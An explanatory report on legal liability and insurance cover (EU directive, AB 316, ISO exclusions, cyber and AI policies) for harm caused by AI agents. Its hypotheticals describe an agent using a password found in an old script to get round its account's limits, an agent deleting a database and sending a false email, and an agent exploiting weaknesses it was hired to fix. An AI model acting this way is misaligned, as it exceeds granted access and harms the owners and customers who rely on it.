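Destroyed or corrupted data is a new kind of damage under the directive, alongside injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage. Only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use professionally. If an agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family photographs, the owner can claim for the laptop and the photographs, but not for the work files. There may be no loss if the owner can restore the data for free.

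These limits exclude nearly all the losses in the deletion case. The rental firms used the erased data for business, and the customers' lost bookings are purely financial losses, which cannot establish a claim on their own. Even if the agent was defective, its manufacturer could owe the firms and the customers nothing under the directive.

The burden of proof is still on the injured person, but courts must sometimes presume a defect or a causal link:

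- They presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- They presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

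The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity. To benefit from a presumption, claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works.

The pharmacist's approval matters much less here than in negligence. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage, so a careless approval does not lower what the developer owes. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone they are responsible for, can do that. Liability is also not reduced when a hacker exploits a security flaw, whereas the Taskforce would usually excuse a developer whose system a criminal misused.

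Several defences remain. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of the company that made it. The most important defence for AI is probably the development risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew. A developer might argue that nobody could have found the particular input that makes its model fail. A claimant could answer that the defect was the model's general unreliability, which everybody knew about. As with foreseeability, the result depends on how generally the court describes the problem.

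A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished theirs. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress. Inside Privacy (2026) listed the same three on 17 August. Reed Smith expected Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn.

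The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December, because a correction moved the start forward by a day. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. National laws will also differ. For example, Finland does not allow the development risk defence, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain.

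### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

In Hart and Honoré's terms, the law stops defendants from treating the AI system as the stranger with the petrol. The claimant must still prove every part of an existing claim. The law applies equally to developers and users, so in the deletion case neither could blame the agent, but each could blame the other. The ban may be easy to avoid, because a developer who cannot argue that the agent decided by itself to delete the data can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Both arguments may rest on the same evidence of the model's unpredictability.

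### Proposals in Washington

The White House wants to rely on lawsuits for much of the regulation of AI. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He has also ruled out having the government shield them from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

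Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts doubtful. Few precedents address who pays for damage caused by agents or how careful companies must be, and both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, yet "no one could be liable under current law". That claim fits the hacking statute but is too sweeping as a description of negligence.

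Members of Congress have proposed several changes, none of which has become law:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
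- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws, which might include AB 316.

The first and third proposals keep the idea of reasonable conduct, so a claim for the lost bookings would still involve arguments about carelessness and foreseeability. Trahan's draft would change the outcome most, because third parties like the rental customers could sue a developer that had done nothing wrong. An earlier discussion draft, from March, also covered deployers. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains that the draft would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

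### When nobody was careless

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose the dosing program makes two million recommendations a year and, even with every reasonable precaution, one in 500,000 contains a dangerous error that the pharmacist misses. The program will injure about four patients a year, and under negligence law none of them can recover anything from the developer, which keeps the revenue from all two million recommendations. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, had already argued that liability law handles unforeseeable harm poorly, and proposed a compensation fund.

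Defenders of existing law reply that "reasonable care" is more demanding than this argument assumes. A court can find it unreasonable to use AI for a task at all, however well the developer built the system. Herbosch thinks AI calls for targeted refinements to tort law, not an overhaul. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) objects to calling AI "autonomous" or "unpredictable", because people build and apply these systems. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that the chain from human conduct to harm runs through so many people's decisions.

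Abungu also thinks negligence law can cope, but only if American courts relax the foreseeability requirement for personal injuries. Abungu argues that developers choose to make systems opaque when they put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability, so they should not benefit when those systems behave unexpectedly. On this view, courts should readily accept that developers owe a duty to people whom agents might injure, but still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer breached that duty and how directly the harm followed. This would help the patient whose overdose had a strange cause, but not the four patients injured despite every reasonable precaution, because they could not prove a breach.

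The argument that existing law is enough is therefore more convincing about finding a responsible person than about compensating everyone who is injured. The Taskforce accepts that some people will bear their own losses. Strict liability would shift those losses to developers, who could spread them through their prices. But developers might also withdraw a program that prevents more injuries than it causes. If pharmacists working alone would have injured forty patients a year, withdrawing the program would leave patients worse off.

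The four patients may get no compensation even under the EU's directive, because it covers only harm caused by a defect. The developer could argue that the public is not entitled to expect a program that never errs. The patients could point to the directive's example of an obvious malfunction, a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A bottle manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that only one bottle in a million explodes. But the exploding bottle differs from the others, whereas every copy of the dosing program is identical. A court would have to decide whether a rare bad recommendation is more like the one faulty bottle or a known limitation of the whole design.

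## What do insurers exclude when they exclude AI?

A company that owes damages for an AI system's mistake may expect its liability insurer to pay them. In the United States, businesses usually insure against claims by outsiders with a commercial general liability policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI from these policies. The clauses apply whether or not anyone was careless or could have foreseen the harm. Disputes will be about which systems count as generative AI and how closely a system must be connected to the harm.

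### How a general liability policy works

Under Coverage A, the insurer pays what the company legally owes for accidental bodily injury or property damage. Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misappropriation of advertising ideas, as My Construction Expert explains. The insurer normally also has to defend the company in court, so it pays the lawyers even if the claim fails.

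An exclusion is a clause that removes a class of losses from cover. An insurer can add one with an endorsement, a page that changes the terms of the standard policy. Until recently, standard policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered AI-related losses like any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

Suppose a company that makes grinding machines has a chatbot write the operating manual. The manual tells workers to run the grinding wheel at 5,300 revolutions per minute, although the safe limit is 3,500. An engineer approves the text without noticing the error. A worker at a customer's factory follows the manual, the wheel breaks apart, and a fragment injures a colleague. The colleague sues the manufacturer and wins $1 million. If the manufacturer's policy has no AI exclusion, this is an ordinary claim under Coverage A, and the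 insurer pays the $1 million, up to the policy's limit, and the cost of the defence.

Coverage A of the standard policy covers damage to tangible property, and the policy does not count electronic data as tangible, so the insurer would not pay for the data erased in the deletion case even without an AI exclusion. But the cloud provider could sue for defamation over the false email, and that claim would come under Coverage B.

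### The endorsements of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms for American insurers. According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, explains that insurers had asked for a way to deal with generative AI. ISO responded with three optional endorsements for general liability, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces:

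- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, so it affects both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 affects only Coverage B.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed operations, meaning harm from goods already sold or work already finished.

All three define generative AI as any machine-based "system or model" that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", including but not limited to text, images, audio, video and code.

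The AI exclusion names a technology but doesn't mention anyone's use of it, or even its output. It would therefore apply to the grinding machine's manual even if the manufacturer had bought the text from a freelance writer who secretly used a chatbot. ISO's new assault exclusion, issued at the same time, does specify conduct, including the attack itself, anyone's failure to prevent it, and an employer's careless hiring or supervision of the attacker.

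The phrase "system or model" is broad enough to include a bare model or a whole agent. A harness can be part of a system that is trained on data, even though the harness itself is not. A policyholder is therefore unlikely to succeed by arguing that the model only wrote a command and that ordinary software did the damage.

### Does "content or responses" include a tool call?

A tool call almost certainly counts as content. The delete command in the deletion case is text, and arguably code, and ISO's list includes both. It also makes no difference whether the harm was part of the task. Suppose an agent told to reduce an office's heating bill switches the heating off on a freezing night, and a pipe bursts and floods the shop downstairs. The flood is a side effect, but the insurer can argue that the property damage arose out of generative AI just as much as if flooding the shop had been the task.

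Vision systems are harder to classify. One example is a camera system trained only to mark parts on a production line "pass" or "fail". Big "I" distinguishes regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates new content. By that distinction, the camera system is not generative. An insurer could answer that ISO wrote "content *or responses*", and that "pass" is a response to a picture. The policyholder probably has the better argument, because on the insurer's reading nearly every trained system would be generative AI and the word "generative" would add nothing.

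The factory could also inspect its parts with a general-purpose model that can write text. ISO's definition depends on what a system can do, so that model is generative AI even if the factory only uses it to label parts "pass" or "fail". If the model missed a crack, the insurer would have a much stronger case for refusing to pay than if a system that can only inspect parts had missed the same crack.

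### Berkley's exclusion and the Lloyd's specimen

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion, written for specialist policies that protect company directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full clause, which excludes any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Its examples include content made with AI, failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI, products that incorporate AI, and promises made by a chatbot. A claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada would fit the last example.

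Berkley's definition of AI borrows the EU AI Act's list of outputs but omits the Act's requirement that the system operate with some autonomy. A system that produces predictions or decisions therefore qualifies, so the pass-or-fail camera is clearly AI. The exclusion also applies to *alleged* use of AI. If the injured worker's lawyers wrongly claimed that a chatbot had written the manual, an insurer using this wording could still try to refuse cover.

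In its National Law Review article, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth predicts disputes. Few of the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges who deal with insurance policies can tell what happens inside an AI system.

Similar wording has reached London. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association's wordings forum in April, offered a specimen definition of AI in the same words as Berkley's, and an absolute exclusion that is almost the same too. The slides also listed several rival definitions, which would draw the boundary in different places:

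- The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re defines generative AI as systems that create new content "in response to user prompts". In the deletion case, nobody prompted the agent to delete anything, and it wrote the command after reading a file. A policyholder could argue that the command was therefore not a response to a user. The insurer would answer that the whole run was a response to the user's task.
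- A Lloyd's Market Association study describes AI as automated software that "generates information outputs" from a statistical model. This includes the pass-or-fail camera, but it is debatable whether a command to a machine is information.
- The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's "a technology that is autonomous" doesn't mention outputs at all, so a tool call and a paragraph of advice are equally easy to include.

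Two American insurers filed their own, less workable definitions. Frederick Mutual's was circular, which leaves a court to fall back on the term's ordinary meaning. Philadelphia, which later withdrew its filing, defined generative AI as the content itself, not the system that makes it. The difference matters when a system fails to produce anything. If a model monitoring a boiler fails to raise an alarm, the resulting explosion might arise out of the model, but it is hard to say that it arose out of any content.

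*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another wording already in use, which excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the insured". This wording accepts a looser connection to AI than ISO's clause does, but it applies only if the insured used the AI. If the manufacturer's freelance writer had secretly used a chatbot, the manufacturer could argue that it had not used generative AI itself.

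### How courts read "arising out of"

IRMI, which publishes reference works on insurance, explains that a company making a claim must first show that the claim falls within the policy's basic promise of cover. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, and they resolve ambiguity against the insurer because it supplied the wording.

These rules favour policyholders, but they are of limited help with the phrase "arising out of". Several cities sued a gun manufacturer to recover what gun violence had cost them in medical and other services. The manufacturer's insurance policies excluded harm arising out of its products, and it argued that the phrase was ambiguous. Cantero (2005), in *Taurus Holdings, Inc. v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company*, wrote for the Supreme Court of Florida that the exclusion applied. PropertyCasualty360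 (2008) explains that the court found the phrase unambiguous and broader than "caused by". It can mean "flowing from" or "having a connection with", and it requires some causal connection but not proximate cause, the closer link that courts usually require before awarding damages. Because the court found no ambiguity, the rule about ambiguous words did not help the manufacturer.

The decision is still influential. On 31 August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, repeated that the phrase has a broad meaning under Florida law, even in an exclusion.

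New York courts ask whether the claim could exist but for the excluded activity. In one case, a man was hurt while unloading a shipping trailer, an activity the policy excluded. He blamed a defective lift, but the exclusion still applied because the court looked at the general nature of the operation, not the precise cause of the accident.

The exclusion for losses "arising out of asbestos" is perhaps the closest parallel to an AI exclusion, because both name a substance or technology rather than conduct. A manufacturer facing thousands of asbestos claims argued that "asbestos" meant the raw mineral and not finished products that contained it. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit disagreed. Judge Vanaskie held that "arising out of" requires but-for causation under Pennsylvania law, and that the losses would not have happened without asbestos in some form. A company that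 tried to distinguish "generative AI" from the text it produces would face the same objection.

Some courts are stricter about causation. Hunton describes *Green*, a dispute over whether an insurer had to defend the entertainer Bill Cosby. Women who had accused him of sexual assault sued him for defamation over his denials, and the insurer relied on an exclusion for harm arising out of sexual misconduct. The court held that the exclusion applies only if the excluded conduct directly caused the harm, and that a claim involving the same subject is not enough. But in *Trident Seafoods*, decided under Washington law, a federal court thought it unnecessary to analyse causation. Nesbitt (2016), in *Court split 'arising out of' insurance policy exclusions*, reports that California's courts agree that "arising out of" is broad when it grants cover but disagree about what it means in an exclusion.

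English law differs in presuming that an exclusion applies only if the excluded event was the proximate cause of the loss, which would matter for policies written at Lloyd's. Clifford Chance (2024) describes a Court of Appeal decision that applied this presumption to a pollution exclusion, partly because other clauses in the same policy said "directly or indirectly caused by" when they meant something looser. Berkley's "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" is looser than "caused by", but a policyholder could argue that an insurer who wanted to include indirect causes could have written "directly or indirectly".

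Even an exclusion that requires proximate cause can apply when a person's later act also caused the damage. The University of Exeter found an unexploded Second World War bomb next to its campus, experts detonated it where it lay, and the blast damaged university buildings. The insurer relied on a war exclusion. The Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the dropping of the bomb in 1942 and the decision to detonate it were both proximate causes of the damage, so the exclusion applied. A person's later act, such as following the manual, might therefore not save a claim from an AI exclusion in England either.

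### Who pays the $1 million?

Assume that the chatbot invented the wrong speed and a human writer would have copied the right one from the engineers' notes.

| Wording | Is the injured worker's $1 million excluded? |
|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | No, the insurer pays |
| CG 40 47 | Yes in a state with a broad or but-for test; arguable if the cause must be direct |
| CG 40 48 | No, because bodily injury comes under Coverage A |
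| CG 35 08 | As for CG 40 47, but only if the manufacturer's cover for its products is in the separate form that CG 35 08 changes |
| Berkley's exclusion or the Lloyd's specimen | Almost certainly, if an insurer put it in a general liability policy |
| "In any way involving" use "by the insured" | Yes, because the manufacturer itself used the chatbot |
| Frederick Mutual's circular definition | Probably, because a chatbot is generative AI in the ordinary sense |
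| Philadelphia's definition | Probably, because the worker followed the content |

Where the exclusion applies, the manufacturer has to pay the $1 million itself, and the engineer's approval may not change that. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that if an error in an AI-assisted drawing contributes to an injury, the insurer may rely on the exclusion even if staff reviewed and approved the drawing. In New York, too, the injury would not have happened but for the chatbot, regardless of how many people reviewed its work.

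The result could change if the engineers' notes had contained the wrong speed and the chatbot had copied it. A human writer would have copied it too, so the injury would have happened anyway, and the insurer would have to pay under a but-for test. In Florida, the insurer could still argue that the injury flowed from a machine-written manual, but it would need to show some causal connection beyond the chatbot's involvement.

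A court may decide the dispute on the evidence before it applies any of these tests. The insurer must prove that generative AI produced the sentence with the wrong speed, and the manufacturer may not have kept the drafts. What the manufacturer argues in one court may also hurt it in another. It might plead against the injured worker that nobody could have foreseen such an error from the chatbot, which would help the insurer show that the injury arose out of generative AI.

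The injured worker's lawyers also have some influence over cover, because an insurer usually decides whether to defend a lawsuit by reading the complaint. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that cover can depend less on the technology than on how claimants frame their case. If the lawyers allege only that the manual was wrong, the insurer will probably have to defend the manufacturer at first. If they also allege that the machine lacked a proper guard, part of the claim is unrelated to AI, and the insurer generally has to defend the whole claim, as Policyholder Pulse explains. It may still refuse to pay any damages it can later tie to the chatbot.

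### Correlated losses and little history

Insurers worry that AI can repeat one mistake many times. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anybody notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* similarly notes that a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands of customers, while an employee's bad email reaches one.

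Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 manufacturers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim over a faulty manual. On average there will be ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the errors are independent, the insurer will almost never see more than 20 claims in a year, so it can charge each manufacturer somewhat over $10,000 and be fairly safe. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same chatbot to write their manuals, and there is a 1% chance per year that an update puts an error into every manual. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will have no claims in most years and $1 billion in claims in about one year in 100.

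The insurer also has little basis for the 1%. Lyons points to the lack of loss history, and Fenwick adds that AI systems are opaque and that their possible losses are hard to model. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

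### The objection that little cover would be left

Policyholders object that AI is now used in so much ordinary work that a broad exclusion could remove most of the coverage they paid for. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply with a crucial typo. The employee should have caught it, and insurers would once have treated it as human error, but a broad exclusion could apply because AI suggested the words. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Matt Levin making much the same point about a builder who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job without it.

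Nick Studer of the large broker Marsh said it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of many ordinary losses (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. Marsh has a commercial interest in broad cover because it arranges insurance for businesses, but the difficulty it describes is real. When AI contributes a little to almost every loss, a test that requires only some causal connection to AI no longer separates excluded losses from covered ones.

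The insurers' reasons support a narrower exclusion than the one they have. CG 40 47 treats a typo in one email the same way as a fault in a model that a thousand manufacturers share, although the typo will not produce thousands of claims. An insurer worried about correlated losses could instead limit the total it pays for any one fault. Yet the pass-or-fail vision system that Lyons uses to explain the danger may not be generative AI under ISO's definition. Shumaker advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for AI used merely as a tool and for losses to which something other than AI also contributed.

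Sources also disagree about whether the endorsements remove any cover. PropertyCasualty360 says that general liability policies never contemplated harm from generative AI, so ISO's forms clarify what insurers already intended. But it also says that attaching one will generally reduce cover, which could not happen if the cover had never existed. Crawford concludes that policies without an exclusion do cover AI losses, and that insurers know this.

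### How far the forms have spread

Insurers in most American states must file a new form with the state's regulator before they use it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, compared with none a year earlier. Of those records, 2,369 were already in force. Filings peaked in February. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April.

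The 2,369 are filing records, not policies, despite that article's title. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may add only to its riskier customers' policies, or never use. In July, Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the endorsements. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who also spoke to Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt them quickly but thinks competition may limit this, because customers can go to an insurer with a narrower exclusion. Other insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

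The same Big "I" article reports data from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed between January and late April were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company's main policy reaches its limit. A manufacturer could therefore have cover for the first $1 million of a claim and none above it. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of the filings. Their objections were mostly that the wording was too broad, the definition of generative AI was inadequate, or the exclusion conflicted with a state's AI laws.

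In Britain, some insurers are instead writing AI cover expressly into their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Cyber insurance or dedicated AI policies may also cover some of what general liability insurers exclude.

McMullin said in July that no leading case had yet shown how courts will interpret the AI exclusions. She expects the first disputes to be over policies for directors and professionals, where Berkley's wording applies, because shareholders are already suing companies over statements the companies made about AI.

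In the closest ruling so far, Husch Blackwell reports, a Delaware court relieved Meta's insurers of any duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children from its social media platforms. The case did not involve an AI exclusion. General liability insurance covers accidents, and the court held that the harm was not accidental because Meta had intended the design choices that led to it. Barnes & Thornburg criticises this reasoning because most courts treat an intentional act as an accident if nobody expected or intended the result. Under that usual rule, the grinding wheel injury is an accident, because the manufacturer meant to use a chatbot but not to print a dangerous speed. But an insurer following the Delaware court's approach might argue that choosing to publish machine-written instructions was a design decision, and refuse to pay even without an AI exclusion.

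## Which losses caused by AI agents do cyber and AI policies cover?

General liability policies do not usually treat electronic data as property, so a company whose agent erases its records would probably claim on its cyber policy. Cyber insurance covers losses such as data restoration, lost income and ransom demands, but usually only after an event defined in the policy, called the trigger. Insurers wrote most of these triggers with intruders in mind, and an agent that destroys records using a password its owner gave it is not an intruder. Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, which may pay when a system makes more mistakes than agreed or when someone makes a claim over a false output.

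### An agent with its own account

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its customer records on its own server and uses an agent to merge duplicates:

1. An administrator creates an account that lets the agent edit and delete records.
2. The agent logs in with that account.
3. It mistakes 40,000 separate customers for duplicates and deletes them.
4. The database carries out the commands because the account allows them.
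5. The wholesaler cannot ship orders for three days.

Nobody broke in, stole a password or planted malicious code. The wholesaler could argue that permission to merge duplicates did not include deleting real customers' records, so step 3 was an unauthorised use of its server. But few people would call it a security breach if an employee deleted the wrong folder.

Now suppose the agent's own account cannot delete anything, but the agent finds an administrator's password in an old script and logs in with it, much as the agent in the deletion case uses a token it found. The wholesaler's argument is better here because nobody gave the agent that password. An employee who borrowed a colleague's login to get around a restriction would be using the server without authorisation. The insurer could reply that the password was valid, that the wholesaler had let the agent read the script, and that a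 company cannot break into its own server.

The answer depends on whether the password authorises anyone who has it, only particular users, or only use for the purpose for which it was issued. The agent's instructions may also matter. A rule against using other people's passwords would strengthen the wholesaler's case, while an instruction to finish the job by any available means would strengthen the insurer's.

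### Two current policies

Tokio Marine HCC's specimen policy for British businesses (2026) and Arch Insurance's specimen *Arch CyPro Policy* (2025) would treat the wholesaler differently. Both count "unauthorised access" to a computer system and "unauthorised use" of it as a breach. Neither definition requires a human intruder, so a company could probably show a breach if another firm's model entered its systems, as happened in July 2026.

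Arch's definition of a breach also includes "Access to, loss or theft of a System Password", which seems to describe exactly what the agent did with the old script. But read literally, this wording would make every ordinary login a breach, so a court would probably require the access to be improper, and the parties would again dispute authorisation. Arch also defines a system password as "confidential and protected", and the insurer could argue that a password left in a script was neither.

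If the wholesaler had bought cover for both business interruption and data recovery, the likely results would be:

| Loss | Tokio Marine HCC | Arch |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit, agent used its own account | Probably covered | Covered if the wholesaler chose the option for system failures and the deletion caused an "outage" |
| Restoring data, agent used its own account | Arguable | Probably not covered |
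| Either loss, agent used the borrowed password | As above, because neither cover requires a breach | Covered if the login was a breach |

Tokio Marine HCC's business interruption cover includes any unplanned "outage, interruption, failure, suspension or degradation of service", and lists administrative error as a possible cause. The wholesaler can therefore claim its lost profit even if no intruder was involved, although it must bear the loss during an initial waiting period. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that there is "possibly no trigger" when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials. That warning is fair for Arch's data recovery cover but too pessimistic for policies that also insure accidents.

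The cost of recovering the data is harder to claim under Tokio Marine HCC's policy, which covers the destruction of data "caused by a System Failure". Here the destruction caused the failure. The wholesaler could answer that the deletion and the failure were one event, much as Davidson thought that flipping the switch and turning on the light were one act. The policy also excludes losses "resulting solely from routine maintenance", and merging duplicate records looks like routine maintenance.

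Arch pays to restore data only if a network security breach destroyed it, so the claim could depend on whether using the borrowed password counts as a breach. Arch also pays only for an outside recovery expert. Tokio Marine HCC also covers employees' time, but its definition of an employee excludes executives. A founder who spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, could not claim for that time as employee work.

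Tokio Marine HCC's policy applies differently if the data is on a cloud provider's computers, as in the deletion case. The cover for a company's own accidents applies to systems that the company operates. For a provider's systems, the insurer pays if the service fails because of accidental damage to hardware or storage media, a mistake by the provider, or an attack or unauthorised use. A provider that carries out a valid request has arguably made no mistake, so cover again depends on whether using the borrowed token was unauthorised, unless the company can show that it leased and operated the storage itself.

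The company may also be able to claim for a privacy breach, which this policy defines to include "the inability to access or failure to provide Private Information". Customer records contain names and addresses, so the insurer might have to pay for legal advice and for notifying customers, even though nobody outside the company saw the records.

The two insurers also differ over the false email at the end of the deletion case. Tokio Marine HCC covers defamation in any communication the insured company sends out, while Arch covers it only in material distributed "to the general public", which may not include an email to existing customers.

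### What insurers told Reuters

*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), Claims Journal's version of an August Reuters report, found that most cyber insurers were responding to agents by clarifying their policy wording, not by adding exclusions. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". She said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, a cyber policy still covers the losses. This includes losses caused when a hacker uses AI to write malicious code or an agent accidentally lets a hacker in. It doesn't help the wholesaler much, because the agent's mistake didn't lead to a conventional attack.

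MSIG and Beazley were also reviewing their policies. Ryan Kratz, head of cyber for North America at MSIG USA, expected insurers to keep revising their wording as AI becomes able to find weaknesses and attack without human help. A Beazley spokesperson said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that Beazley was developing new cover. In these statements, neither person said whether an agent's mistake, with no attacker involved, would trigger an existing policy.

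Some executives told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions. One possible exclusion is for an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. It is unclear whether the wholesaler's agent worked "as designed". Its designers built it to read the records, compare them and delete the ones it judged to be duplicates, and it did so, but they did not want it to delete real customers. If "as designed" means only that the software ran without a technical fault, most bad decisions by agents would be non-cyber events.

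Reuters gives an even harder example. A company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Because the agent had permission at the start, the insurer would have to decide at which step, if any, that permission ended.

Coalition, another cyber insurer, has taken a firmer position. Its *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) distinguishes AI as the route by which a threat arrives, as in a deepfake scam, from AI as the cause of the loss, as when an agent accidentally deletes a database. Coalition promises that its cover is "built to absorb" failures of the second kind. But neither the table of insured scenarios in that paper nor the one in Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* includes a deletion. An earlier endorsement from Coalition (2024) extends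 the definition of a security failure to cases where AI caused computer security to fail. An agent using its own valid account has not obviously caused such a failure, so the wholesaler would still have to find suitable wording elsewhere in the policy.

Even a policy that explicitly covers AI may pay less than the customer expects. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy with a separate $500,000 limit for AI claims.

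### Policies for AI mistakes

Dedicated AI insurance is still a small part of the market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from conventional policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if customers doubt their existing cover.

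The reinsurer Munich Re has sold AI cover, called aiSure, since 2018. Its policies often back a guarantee that an AI company gives its customers. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company could guarantee that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re would pay for the losses from any it missed. Munich Re also insures businesses against errors by their own AI, such as a quality-control system that lets too many faulty cars through. Nobody has to be legally liable for Munich Re to pay.

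Whether a policy pays can also depend on how the AI's work compares with a person's. In one example, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. The bank already had professional indemnity insurance against overvaluation by its human valuers.

A model can miss its target even if nobody was careless. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two causes. The inputs may change, for example when a lender starts to receive applications from a different group of people. The right answers for the same inputs may also change, for example when a once-safe kind of borrower begins to default more often. Munich Re examines a model's development and past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform, and sets the premium accordingly.

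aiSure offers AI providers up to €15 million of cover through a partnership with the insurer Mosaic. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depends on the model and on the guarantee its provider has given. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* explains that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under cyber insurance and under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty technology services. If a provider carelessly gave an agent too much access, Mosaic could therefore treat the loss as falling under those policies instead of aiSure.

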